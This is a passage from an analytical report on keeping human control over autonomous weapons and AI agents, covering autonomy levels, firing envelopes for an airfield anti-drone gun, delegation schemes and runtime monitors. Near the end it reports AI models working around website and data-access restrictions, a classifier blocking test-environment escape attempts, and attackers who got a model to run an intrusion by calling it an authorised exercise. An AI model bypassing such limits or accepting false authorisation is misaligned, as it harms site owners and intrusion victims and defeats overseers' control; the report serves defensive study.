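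The same kind of work can therefore have different maximum levels. An agent may attack an isolated copy of a system at L3, but attacking the live system is L2 and requires approval for each target. Blocking a suspicious internet address can be L3 if the block expires automatically. Changing the code that checks passwords is L2, and the reviewer should form a view before seeing the machine's reasoning. People always make some decisions, including any change to the limits.

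A check is independent only if the checker doesn't share the blind spots of the system it checks. Ghanem proposes to measure this with a ratio:

ρ = (share of programs with a flaw that gets past the checker) ÷ (share of programs with a flaw × share of separately planted flaws that the checker misses)

Suppose an AI model leaves a flaw in 10 percent of its programs, and a second model that checks its work misses 20 percent of the flaws that testers planted separately. If the two fail independently, flaws should slip through in 2 percent of programs, and ρ is 1. If flaws slip through in 6 percent, the checker is three times as likely to miss the first model's flaws as the planted ones, and ρ is 3. Buying the checker from another vendor may not help, since both models may have been trained on much the same public code.

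The rules have a gap that would be serious for weapons. Ghanem defines L3 as a level for reversible actions with limited consequences, but the rule for assigning levels also allows an urgent, irreversible action at L3 if an independent check exists. Read literally, it would let a gun fire without approval whenever time was short and a reliable second sensor confirmed the first one's reading. Ghanem does not apply the scheme to physical systems and notes that they would need separate treatment because their actions are often irreversible.

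Nobody has yet shown that these ceilings prevent harm. Ghanem reports no new experiment but lists four hypotheses and the results that would refute them. One is that, when there are many actions to review, checking a sample of those within set limits catches more errors than having a person approve every action. If that is false, L3 loses one of its main advantages over L2. There is better evidence that machines can do the work. In the final of DARPA's 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68 percent of those they found.

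### Synthesized Command and Control

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) of the US National Defense University worry that people can keep a formal role while their judgment counts for less and less. Their model, Synthesized Command and Control, has five levels of autonomy and specifies the form of human engagement each level requires.

| Level | What the system does | What people must do |
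|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, recommends | Interpret and check its outputs |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and predicts outcomes | Question its assumptions and logic |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out tasks within set limits | Intervene at planned points and carry out compulsory reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Chooses and carries out actions within a defined mission | Build in ethical constraints and accountability |
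| 5. High | Directs itself across complex environments | Validate it before deployment and limit its use through doctrine and institutional control |

The right-hand column improves on the loop labels because it gives a trainer or inspector something to look for. At levels 4 and 5, though, almost everything in it happens before the mission. The scheme is therefore close to Wood's view that people can control a weapon through limits they set before launch, even though Annett and Giordano want to preserve human judgment while the system runs.

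The scheme calls for deeper human involvement when a mission's risk is high and more autonomy, with safeguards, when time is short. A drone attack on an airfield is both risky and fast, and the scheme has no rule for which consideration should take priority.

*Synthesized Command & Control*, a second article by the same two writers, published in Breaking Defense, argues that approval of the final strike comes too late. By then, software may have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, so the person chooses from whatever is left. The article proposes writing the commander's intent into the software from the start. It represents the system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), in which low frequencies stand for things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent, and high frequencies stand for quick reactions to events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part of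 the spectrum, and the result, S(f), is what the system does.

The diagnosis is persuasive, but the mathematics is closer to a metaphor than a design. It is unclear what frequency a rule such as "do not fire over houses" would have, and weakening a kind of behaviour does not forbid it. A figure in the article also uses S(f) for the supervisor's constraints instead of the resulting behaviour. The two articles disagree about interruptions as well. The first calls for mandatory human checkpoints at set thresholds of escalation, while the second objects to halting an automated process at a crucial point to ask for human input. A framework could combine built-in intent with a few compulsory stops, but somebody would have to choose which decisions require a stop.

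Neither article reports a trial. Annett and Giordano have yet to show that operators under time pressure would question a system's assumptions as level 2 requires, or that software could turn a commander's intent into weights without distorting it. They are working on a version based on fuzzy logic, which would treat authority as a matter of degree.

### The airfield, stage by stage

The four-stage model gives the commander a workable starting point, with the jammers and the gun kept apart where their risks differ.

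| Stage | Who acts | Who can override | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The system scans the sky and tracks every object | The operator can redirect a camera or open the unfiltered feed | No person can watch the whole sky, and looking harms nobody |
| Analysing it | The system labels each track hostile, friendly or unknown, and gives its reasons | The operator can change any label, and "friendly" blocks both weapons at once | Software compares tracks with flight plans faster, but the operator may know about an unannounced helicopter |
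| Deciding | The system chooses when to jam, within the commander's limits. For the gun it proposes a target, and the operator decides | The operator can veto jamming or refuse a shot. The commander can withdraw either weapon | An operator can switch off a jammer but can't recall a shell |
| Acting | The system jams, or aims and fires the gun after approval | The operator can stop either weapon at any moment | A drone moves too fast for a person to aim well by hand |

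Jamming is only partly reversible. A friendly drone that loses its radio link may crash before anyone switches the jammer off, so the commander should also rule out jamming on the frequencies that friendly drones use. The gun must hold fire if no one responds, unlike the naval design, which proceeds if no one objects before the countdown ends.

Coactive design helps fill in what the table leaves out. Before approving a shot, the operator needs a live picture of the target and a clear sign of which track the gun is following. The system should always request approval in the same way and early enough for the operator to look. A stop command has to work immediately, even in the middle of a burst.

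If ten drones come at once, the operator won't be able to approve every shot in time. The commander can accept that some drones will get through, or decide beforehand to let the gun fire without approval in one sector, perhaps over empty ground that friendly aircraft never cross. In that sector, the gun would move from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale if the operator still had time to veto a shot, and to level 7 or higher if not.

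## Setting limits and delegating within them

If the airfield commander lets the gun fire without approval in one sector, written limits have to replace the operator's approval, and the commander needs a way to tell whether those limits are tight enough. According to *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 report that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) produced with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), people who use an autonomous weapon must be reasonably certain of its effects in the particular place where they use it. By that test, the commander should be able to say before an attack what the gun might hit and what it won't.

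### Writing the envelope

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) suggest writing the limits on weapons as if-then rules. The "if" part covers the mission, the place and how the weapon performs its task, and the "then" part states what kind of human control the law should require. An envelope in this form needs to specify the task, the target type, the area, the duration, the number of actions, the conditions that cancel permission, and what the system does when it loses contact.

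A delegated task should be a single action with a clear purpose, such as "shoot down drones approaching the runway." An order to "defend the airfield" is too broad because it could also cover firing at a truck near the gate.

The target type is harder to specify, because a weapon recognises targets only by features it can measure, such as heat, weight, speed or radio emissions. It cannot measure legal protection, which can change in a moment, for instance when a soldier surrenders. The ICRC (2022) therefore suggests restricting targets to objects that are military by nature. The Mark 60 CAPTOR, a Cold War seabed mine, had a narrow target profile. It launched a torpedo at submarines but not at surface ships. Deveraux, who describes the mine, also imagines a much looser profile, in which armed drones watching an enemy supply road might attack any group of three or more vehicles, or anything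 that carries fuel in bulk. Three cars full of refugees or a civilian fuel tanker would fit this profile, so it would be safe only on a road that civilians never use.

Area and duration affect how much can change after the commander gives permission. The US military developed the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small flying weapon that searched for its own ground targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense whom Deveraux quotes, says leaders feared unintended attacks, especially as the search area or mission length increased.

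A cap on the number of shots limits the damage if the system repeats a mistake. The last two items specify when permission ends early and what happens if the operator loses contact with the system. A weapon that loses contact can stop, return to a set place or destroy itself. Deveraux notes that US policy already requires autonomous weapons to return or self-destruct if they can't finish the mission within their limits and can't get new instructions. He considers this a burden on units with poor communications.

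The order for the airfield's gun might read as follows. The figures are examples, and a real commander would take them from firing trials and a survey of the ground.

| Item | Order for firing without approval |
|---|---|
| Task | Shoot down drones flying towards the airfield. Do not fire at anything else. |
| Target type | Fire only at an object that the radar and the camera both identify as a small drone, that is below 300 metres, and that matches no friendly flight. |
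| Area | Fire only in the eastern sector, at drones within 1,500 metres, and only at angles that drop the shells on the fenced ground. |
| Duration | Stop 20 minutes after the operator switches this mode on. The operator may use it only tonight, between 22:00 and 04:00. |
| Number of actions | Engage at most ten drones and fire at most 400 rounds, then go back to asking for approval. |
| Conditions that cancel permission | Stop if a person enters the fenced ground, if a crewed aircraft comes within 5 kilometres, if a sensor fails, or if the operator or commander says so. |
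| Loss of contact | If the link to the operator fails for two seconds, stop firing and turn the barrel to a safe bearing. Keep tracking. Do not fire again until the operator switches the mode back on. |

The word "hostile" is missing on purpose, because the gun can't judge intentions. The commander makes that judgment in advance by assuming that any unlisted small drone flying at the airfield tonight belongs to the enemy. That assumption is fair in a war zone, though it would be wrong about a journalist's drone.

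The rule for lost contact lets an attacker stop the gun from firing by cutting the link. The commander can reduce this risk by using a buried cable instead of radio and by keeping a crew ready to aim the gun by hand.

### Three places to apply control

Most of the order concerns the gun itself, but the commander can also control what surrounds it. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas (2022) lists three things to control: the weapon's parameters, the environment of use, and the interaction between people and the machine during use. She credits the list to the SIPRI report.

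At the airfield, the parameters are the limits on target, area, time and ammunition. Control of the environment includes the fence, the warning signs and an order keeping civilian aircraft away. Armed forces already take similar steps around sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and automatic air defences. Interaction during use depends on the operator's screen, the link to the gun and the stop button.

When one type of control over a weapon is weak, the others need to be stronger. SIPRI gives the example of a ship facing many missiles at once, coming too fast for anyone to assess, so the crew has to rely on tighter parameters and a cleared area. If people live nearby and nobody can clear the area, the weapon needs narrower parameters and closer supervision. If an enemy can jam the link, operators may be unable to supervise the weapon at all, so its parameters have to be strict enough without supervision.

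SIPRI concludes that most situations call for all three kinds of control. Weapons aimed at people probably always need a person who can intervene, because a lawful target can become a protected person within seconds. Weapons aimed only at objects might not need live supervision in a few narrow circumstances. Wood's case against live oversight could therefore hold in some situations, but far fewer than he claims.

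If the commander lets a farmer harvest the eastern field for a week, the fence no longer keeps people out. The gun should then need approval for every shot in that sector, even though the gun hasn't changed. But approval can't make up for every lost safeguard. Puscas warns that weapons with more AI need more complex screens and more training, and that displays meant to explain the AI can make the operator's job harder.

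### Deveraux's four pillars

Setting an envelope leaves open who may write it, who may approve it and what happens after it fails. Deveraux tries to fill those gaps in *A Human-Centric Framework*. In his view, Pentagon policy covers how to get approval to develop an autonomous weapon but gives commanders little guidance on when they may use one. He proposes guidance with four pillars: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

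Certification applies to the people who plan or run missions with these weapons. One organisation, such as the US Army's centre for artillery training, would take charge of doctrine and instruction. Operators would earn a formal qualification through coursework and graded missions in a simulator.

Authority covers what a commander must do before using the weapon and which commanders may use it. Deveraux would consider the requirement for human judgment met once a trained and certified staff has planned a lawful attack. Weapons that hunt deep in enemy territory might need approval from a division or joint task force, while a battalion could approve the use of less controversial ones. He warns against reserving every decision for the most senior leaders, because units would then rarely be able to use the weapons.

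Deveraux proposes two layers of restrictions. The Pentagon could ban some targets everywhere, such as people, or wheeled vehicles that look like civilian ones. For each operation, the staff would then complete a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas, the longest time the weapon may run without human contact, and target limits for each phase. They would also have to state the tactical reason for using an autonomous weapon. Deveraux wants few blanket bans and a demanding checklist because most limits depend on the situation.

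Accountability means that units report and investigate every unintended attack, with help from people who understand the technology, and share what they learn. Deveraux suggests a database of mishaps like the one the US military keeps for aviation safety. Commanders would not automatically lose their jobs over an error.

One of Deveraux's scenarios resembles the airfield. A swarm of small drones forms a protective "bubble" over a unit and crashes into enemy drones. A certified operator supervises with a tablet, and the commander's order sets when the swarm may operate and where it may fly and attack. If the enemy is about to overrun the unit, the commander can release the operator from supervision to join the fight. That may be the right choice for survival, but it removes supervision when the airspace is most chaotic. Deveraux expects the drones to have trouble telling friend from foe, so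 the attack zone would have to be safe even without supervision.

The accountability pillar is weakest far from friendly troops. In Deveraux's scenarios for deep strikes and aerial minefields, many attacks would happen unseen, so mistakes could go unnoticed and uninvestigated. He proposes later reconnaissance and a digital record of every weapon launched, but these would help only if the evidence was still there.

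He also argues that a human is always in the loop, because people design every weapon, give it a mission and decide where to use it. Defined this way, the phrase applies to every weapon, so it can't be used to tell a well-controlled weapon from a badly controlled one. The four pillars don't depend on that definition and are more useful without it.

### Delegating by goals

Limits define what a system may do, but the operator still has to tell it what to achieve. During an attack, the operator has no time to spell out each step. Sports teams deal with the same problem by practising plays and calling them by name. *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) applies this idea to machines. The person and the machine share a model that divides the overall task into successively smaller parts, and the person can delegate at any level. Miller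 and Parasuraman built a prototype "playbook" for planning uncrewed aircraft missions.

The airfield might have a play called "Shield East", which turns the cameras east, jams approaching drones and allows the gun to fire within the limits in the table. An operator in a hurry can call the play by name, while one with more time can change it, for example by ruling out jamming while friendly drones are in the air. The extra instructions take time but give the operator a better idea of what the machine will do.

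Some evidence suggests that this works. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports better performance when people used such an interface to supervise several robots in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. But a game has fixed rules, and a playbook is of little help in a situation nobody has prepared a play for.

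Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, considers missions that an operator can't follow. A cyber-defence program may act too quickly, and an undersea drone may do so little for so long that the operator's attention fades. Devitt proposes that the commander sign an "advance control directive" before the mission. The idea comes from medicine, where patients can sign an advance care directive that records which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide.

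To prepare a directive, the commander works with lawyers, technical specialists and experienced operators. They rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing fast systems and speeding up slow ones so that people can judge each decision. The directive describes the machine, the conditions it can cope with and the missions it may carry out. It also covers the commander's goals and attitude to risk, legal duties, responsibilities, safety procedures, the recovery of damaged equipment and the records the machine must keep. When the machine is out of contact, it compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive and follows the matching plan. It passes its records to the commander when contact returns.

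Devitt admits that the medical precedent is discouraging. Plenty of evidence shows that care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes and few conversations cover every possibility. She replies that people can restrict machines to a few functions, and that a machine will keep following the agreement. The first point is good, because a torpedo sent to disable one ship will meet fewer situations than a dying patient. The second doesn't help, because the machine would still follow the plan after it became outdated.

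She also draws on informed consent. Just as a patient's directive may be invalid if doctors gave misleading information, a commander who signs after hearing only part of the facts about a weapon can't be fully responsible for what it does.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses Devitt's phrase for a looser form of delegation. Many Western armed forces practise "mission command", in which a commander explains a mission's purpose and the intended result, and subordinates choose how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues would extend this practice to machines. They argue that constant human control needs a radio link that an enemy can jam, and gives up the speed that makes autonomous systems worth having.

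A fictional story illustrates the idea. A soldier needs surgery, but enemy missiles make a helicopter rescue too dangerous, so the commander sends the soldier away in a driverless vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses a partly hidden one. The commander tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed, and to send a notification with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and a detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle's message to the commander fails to get through, so the vehicle starts the detour without a reply. The commander approves the detour while it is under way, and the soldier reaches hospital.

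Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as a success, and for an ambulance it probably was, since waiting could have killed the patient. But the ambulance gained freedom when it lost contact, whereas the airfield's gun loses its permission to fire. If a weapon followed the ambulance's rule, an enemy could expand the weapon's authority by jamming its link.

The story also can't show that machines can work this way. An earlier assessment of mission command for armed robots gave a mixed answer on whether machines could act on a commander's intent. Hepworth and colleagues change that answer to "yes" based on events they invented, though they acknowledge that a real system would need the intent in a form a machine can process.

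### Where delegation breaks

The commander's order in the ambulance story, "notify me", could mean "tell me and carry on" or "wait for my permission". Hepworth and colleagues seem to intend the second, because they describe the detour as unapproved and outside the allowed limit. A human driver who had worked with this commander for months might know which one the commander meant. Hepworth and colleagues concede that researchers have not yet measured or even defined a machine's side of such shared understanding.

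As remedies, they propose that the vehicle repeat the mission back before it leaves, that the commander set thresholds for reporting, and that people train with the machine until they know its limits. Repeating the mission would expose some misunderstandings, but both sides could agree on the words "notify me" and discover only at the fallen tree that they interpreted them differently. A commander can prevent this particular misunderstanding by stating what the machine should do if nobody answers.

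Permission can also outlast the conditions that justified it. Devitt recalls the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan in fixed phases nearly led to disaster for the British. She concludes that commanders and machines must both be able to adapt. But a machine that adapts too freely no longer does what the commander approved. One answer is to let it adapt within firm limits and cancel its permission when an assumption fails, as the airfield order does if someone enters the fenced ground. However, the permission stays in force if no sensor detects the change, even one the commander foresaw, such as a person crawling under the fence out of view of the cameras.

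AI agents make both problems worse, because they interpret the instruction and also choose the facts they use to carry it out. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) examines agents that combine data from many sensors and help to manage a battle. A commander might tell such an agent that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and ask it to find that truck. The agent decides which sensors to consult, how to resolve contradictions, and when it has enough evidence. It divides the commander's goal into smaller goals and reorders them as events unfold, and its memory of past missions affects what it treats as a threat. It may also decide when to ask a person for help, and a written rule about when to ask doesn't remove this discretion if a language model interprets the rule.

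Davidovic requires only that human judgment be part of the explanation for an outcome. If an agent has selected and weighed the evidence, its choices mainly explain why one truck was struck and not another. She concludes that such agents can't meet the requirement for human judgment when militaries use them to combine data or manage battles in lethal operations.

She answers three likely objections:

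- Developers and testers exercise judgment before anyone uses the agent. Davidovic replies that their intentions are too remote to explain a particular strike, because the agent changes its plan as it goes.
- A person could monitor the agent as it works. She replies that nobody could keep up with so much data, so the monitor would need another AI to interpret the first one.
- A person still makes the final decision. She compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left out his alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers, but the officer's omission explains the mistake.

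The prosecutor example is persuasive when the person has no practical way to see the rest of the evidence. It is weaker for a slow decision about one target, where an analyst has time to check the original video. Davidovic's argument is also about what such agents would do, and she reports no test of one in use. She thinks a ban is unrealistic, and advises ending reliance on human judgment where it has no real effect, developing better tests, and building some controls that no language model interprets.

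Supporters of delegation have a different view of what human control requires. Hepworth and colleagues say that a chain of people always decides to deploy a system, so responsibility never disappears. They aim to shape the choices open to a machine without predicting each one. Deveraux doubts that people will always be able to explain what learning systems do, and expects policy to rely more on audits after the event. Both replies help establish who should answer for a strike, but neither shows that anyone understood why the system chose that target, the gap Davidovic describes.

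A well-written envelope narrows this gap. Ordinary software can check a compass bearing, a time or a count of rounds without interpreting anything. If the gun never fires outside the eastern sector, the houses to the west are safe because of the commander's order. The target type is the weak point, because if an AI agent combines the radar and camera data and decides what counts as a small drone, its interpretation affects every shot, however firm the other limits are. The commander should therefore insist on a fixed, tested program for identifying targets. An AI agent could still draft new plays between attacks, for people to test before the crew uses them.

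## Enforcing limits while the system runs

The airfield commander's order limits the gun to firing within the eastern sector, but a software fault could still swing the barrel west. The system therefore needs a separate component that checks each command before it takes effect and blocks or replaces any that would break a limit. Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance and the checking component the runtime monitor.

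In May 2016, a run time assurance system saved a student pilot over Arizona. The student lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. Software then took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the incident and notes that the same method works whether a person or a program is flying.

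### A main controller and a simple backup

Suppose the commander also flies a camera drone that must never pass over the houses west of the airfield. A neural network steers it well, but nobody can prove that the network will always respect the boundary. A widely used design called the Simplex architecture would handle this in five steps:

1. The main controller, here the neural network, proposes a command.
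2. The monitor works out whether the drone could still stay inside the boundary after carrying out that command.
3. If it could, the command goes to the motors unchanged.
4. If it couldn't, a switching rule gives control to a backup controller, a short program that only brakes and hovers.
5. Once the drone is safe and stable, the rule returns control to the neural network.

Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the switching rule and the backup, but not the neural network, which they can update without repeating the verification. The Robotarium, a laboratory that lets outsiders run their own code on its robots, uses a similar design. A filter alters any command that would make two robots collide, so the staff don't verify users' code.

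*S3A* (2012) sums up the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists early uses in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics. It also describes a version that runs the backup and the switching logic on a separate chip, which helps protect them if malware infects the main controller.

The backup doesn't have to be simple. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that checks the backup while it runs instead of requiring proof in advance. If the backup can't find a new safe path, the vehicle can follow the last one that passed. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands. For the camera drone, a brake-and-hover program is still the better choice because less in it can go wrong.

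The last step is to return control, which *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows only when the system is both safe and stable. If control returns too early, the neural network may steer the drone straight toward the boundary again, making it jerk back and forth as the two controllers alternate. A "latched" design prevents this by keeping the backup in control until a further condition is met, such as an operator's inspection.

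Simplex can't protect against bad information that the monitor also uses. If the drone and its monitor share a satellite receiver that is wrong by 100 metres, both will register the drone as over the airfield when it is over the houses. An identical second receiver may share the flaw, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. The drone could, for example, check its satellite position against landmarks in camera images.

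Every added part also costs money, can fail and gives an attacker another target. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller could meet the requirements alone. By the same reasoning, a metal stop that keeps the barrel from turning west may be better than any monitor.

### When the monitor must act

A monitor that waits until the drone reaches the boundary will act too late, because the drone needs room to stop. The monitor must therefore act while the backup can still keep the system inside its limit, with some allowance for delay and error.

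To express this mathematically, engineers use a safety function, h(x), that is zero or more while the system can still stay within its limit and negative once it can't. Every command then has to satisfy the barrier condition:

ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

- x is the state of the system. For the drone, this means its distance from the boundary and its speed towards it.
- u is the command, here the drone's acceleration towards the boundary. Braking makes u negative.
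- h(x) is the safety function.
- ḣ(x, u) is the rate at which h changes if the system carries out u.
- α is a function that the designer chooses. It must equal zero when h is zero and rise as h rises.

When h is large, the condition allows commands that reduce h quickly. As h shrinks, the permitted rate of decrease shrinks too, and when h reaches zero, no command may reduce it further. If h starts at zero or above, it therefore stays at zero or above, provided the model of the system's motion is right and an allowed command always exists.

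For the drone, the safety function can be:

h(x) = d − v² ÷ 2b

Here d is the distance to the boundary, v is the speed towards it, and b is the strongest braking available. The fraction is the stopping distance, so h is the distance left after an emergency stop. If the drone flies at 20 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop. Suppose it also takes half a second to start braking, and its measured position may be wrong by 5 metres.

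| Allowance | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | 20² ÷ (2 × 4) | 50 m |
| Delay before braking starts | 20 × 0.5 | 10 m |
| Position error | | 5 m |
| Point at which the monitor acts | | 65 m |

At 65 metres, h is 15 metres, just enough to cover the delay and the position error. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a similar precaution, in which designers shrink the safe region by a margin based on how fast the state can change in one time step.

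The distance at which the monitor must act depends heavily on speed. At 40 metres per second, the drone needs 200 metres to brake, 20 for the delay and 5 for error, so the monitor would have to act 225 metres from the boundary. The distance also depends on how hard the drone can brake. If a tailwind cut the braking to 3 m/s², a drone that began its emergency stop 65 metres from the boundary would cross it by about 12 metres, even with a perfect position reading. Engineers can calculate for the worst wind they expect, but the monitor will then intervene earlier than necessary on calm days.

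A filter can also enforce the barrier condition more gently than a switch to a backup, by changing each command only as much as the condition requires. Suppose the designer lets h fall each second by no more than its current value, and leave aside the allowances for delay and error. The drone could then hold 20 metres per second until it was 70 metres from the boundary. If it were still flying that fast at 60 metres, it would have to brake at 2 m/s², and at 50 metres it would have to brake fully. The filter intervenes earlier than a last-moment switch would, but the flight is smoother.

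These methods require a limit that the system can calculate from measurements, and no one can write a reliable h(x) for whether a person is a civilian.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The software that saved the student pilot, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), repeatedly predicts the path the jet would follow if a recovery began at that moment and compares it with a digital terrain map. The system takes over when the predicted path touches the terrain plus a safety buffer. On the F-16, it always rolls the jet to wings level and then performs a 5g pull. A single manoeuvre is easier to verify than one calculated each time, and pilots already know it from training. The system returns control as soon as the jet will clear the ground.

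Auto GCAS reverses the usual roles because the machine monitors the pilot and can take over, which puts it in conflict with the pilot's authority. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and only then preventing collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, turn the system off, or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, for example, it might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground.

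Because of these concessions, a disoriented pilot can cancel a correct recovery, and the system can't save a pilot who has switched it off. But pilots who distrusted the system would have switched it off anyway. During development, one pilot said that a single false "fly-up", a recovery with no collision imminent, would probably be enough for pilots to switch it off.

The designers therefore needed to know how long the system could wait before starting a recovery. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how many more seconds each pilot could have waited before a recovery would have scraped the ground. From the results, they set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time than that left is not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled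 up.

The system's record since then is good. According to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, it made 1,670 automatic fly-ups over 103 flights without a failure in tests that ended in 2010. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s had it. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The F-35 received it in 2019. Technicians were still maintaining the F-16 version in March 2026, according to a caption in Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

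AFRL also attributes 75 percent of F-16 deaths to flying into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of these accidents. AFRL developed the system, so its 98 percent estimate deserves some caution. The individual rescues are harder to doubt, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has few other ways to survive.

Auto GCAS also handles an easier problem than most monitors do. The terrain is fixed and mapped, and no pilot wants to hit it, so there is almost never a good reason for the pilot's commands to conflict with the system's. A monitor on the airfield's gun has to handle moving people and an enemy who wants to mislead it.

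### Checking permission outside the model

Many limits on AI agents concern permission, such as which data an agent may read or which forms it may submit. A developer can write these limits into the agent's instructions, but the agent might not follow them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including submitting a sensitive form and working around restrictions on data access. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases it had identified to be minimal.

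*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This prevents the agent from acting on outside sites more dependably than another instruction would. But some of the unintended actions got around limits in the tool that fetches web pages, so a limit outside the model is enough only if every route to the action passes through it.

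Anthropic has also built a classifier that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. This resembles Simplex, although a classifier that has to recognise suspicious behaviour is much harder to verify than a program that measures distance.

Burak Oktenli proposes a similar separation for military systems in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. His starting example is a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. The attackers told a model that the operation was an authorised defensive exercise, and the model then carried out most of an intrusion against about thirty organisations. Oktenli argues that an enemy who can influence a model's inputs can often influence what the model treats as permitted. He would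 keep the safeguards inside the model as a first layer but put the binding check in a separate mechanism at the point of action, preferably tied to hardware that the AI can't control.

Each action the system proposes would have one of four outcomes:

- Act: the system goes ahead by itself.
- Hand to a human: a person decides.
- Hold: the system waits for a limited time.
- Abort: the system drops the action, as it must if authorisation doesn't arrive before the hold ends.

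The conditions become stricter as the stakes rise. A drone might move or gather more sensor data without asking, since both are easy to reverse, but it would need a person's explicit approval to attack a target near protected civilian infrastructure. It would also consult a person when its sensor data became less trustworthy.

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026), a design for office software, labels every action reversible, compensable or irreversible. At the same level of uncertainty, a reversible action can proceed under monitoring while an irreversible one goes to a person. The design also separates access from authority. In its insurance example, a junior underwriter has access to the payment system but no authority to approve the case. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), also for office software, blocks an action if any mandatory check fails or gives an unknown result, so a high score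 on one check can't make up for a failure on another.

"Hold" is the outcome most likely to cause trouble, because the situation can change while the system waits. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) requires every hold to have a deadline and a stated result if the deadline passes. That result can never be permission to act. If the missing information or approval arrives in time, the system runs all its checks again. For example, if the operator approved a shot just as a medical helicopter entered the gun's sector, the approval would still be valid, but the repeated checks would stop the shot.

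Oktenli also warns that a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm, which checking one action at a time will miss. His proposal doesn't clearly solve this, because a check at the point of action also covers only that action unless it keeps a history. The airfield's cap of 400 rounds is a simple limit on a whole sequence of actions. Such limits would be much harder to write for an AI agent that moves sensors, ranks targets and drafts orders.

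The evidence for Oktenli's approach comes from his own simulations. In *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, a research proposal addressed to DARPA, he reports 350 runs of a related design, also his, that reduces a vehicle's freedom as its sensors become less reliable. The design took unsafe actions 3.4 percent of the time, against 18.7 percent for Simplex switching. He proposes 75 runs with a small physical rover to test whether the results hold on real hardware.

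### Tying each action to a responsible person

A permission check can stop an unauthorised action, but an investigator may still be unable to tell who was legally responsible for an authorised one. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) call this the "legal attribution gap" in *Law at the Speed of AI*. Existing software protocols can confirm that an agent exists and has technical permission to use a system, but they can't establish what legal authority it acted under or whether anyone validly granted it.

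The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a proposal published in November 2026, would register each AI system as a legal object linked to at least one identified legal person, such as a company. Each system would carry "smart legal instruments", which are legal terms that a computer can evaluate, cryptographically linked to the system. The computer would evaluate these terms each time the system acts, taking account of the law then in force. The architecture also provides for revoking the system's authority.

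This architecture and Oktenli's check both test an action as it happens, using rules outside the model. Oktenli's check determines only whether the system may act now, while Blycha and colleagues would also establish who answers for the action and under which law. At the airfield, the commander's order could become a legal instrument, and the record of every shot would lead back to it. That would help an investigator, but it wouldn't make the shot safer if the order was bad.

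The legal architecture is also much harder to build. It needs a trustworthy register, and a gun that has lost contact might not receive a change to its instructions. A clause about "excessive" harm has to be interpreted, and if a language model does this, Davidovic's objection to AI agents applies here too. Blycha and colleagues list a formal threat model and empirical validation among their open questions, so the architecture is still a design, and nobody has measured its benefits.

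### When stopping is dangerous

Oktenli wants a system to do nothing by default when it lacks the authority to act. This is sensible for a missile strike or a payment, where waiting usually does less harm than a mistake, but it can be disastrous when the system is already moving or protecting someone. For example, the lowest authority level in his rover design disables the motors. A rover would roll to a halt, but a drone with the same rule would fall onto whatever was below it.

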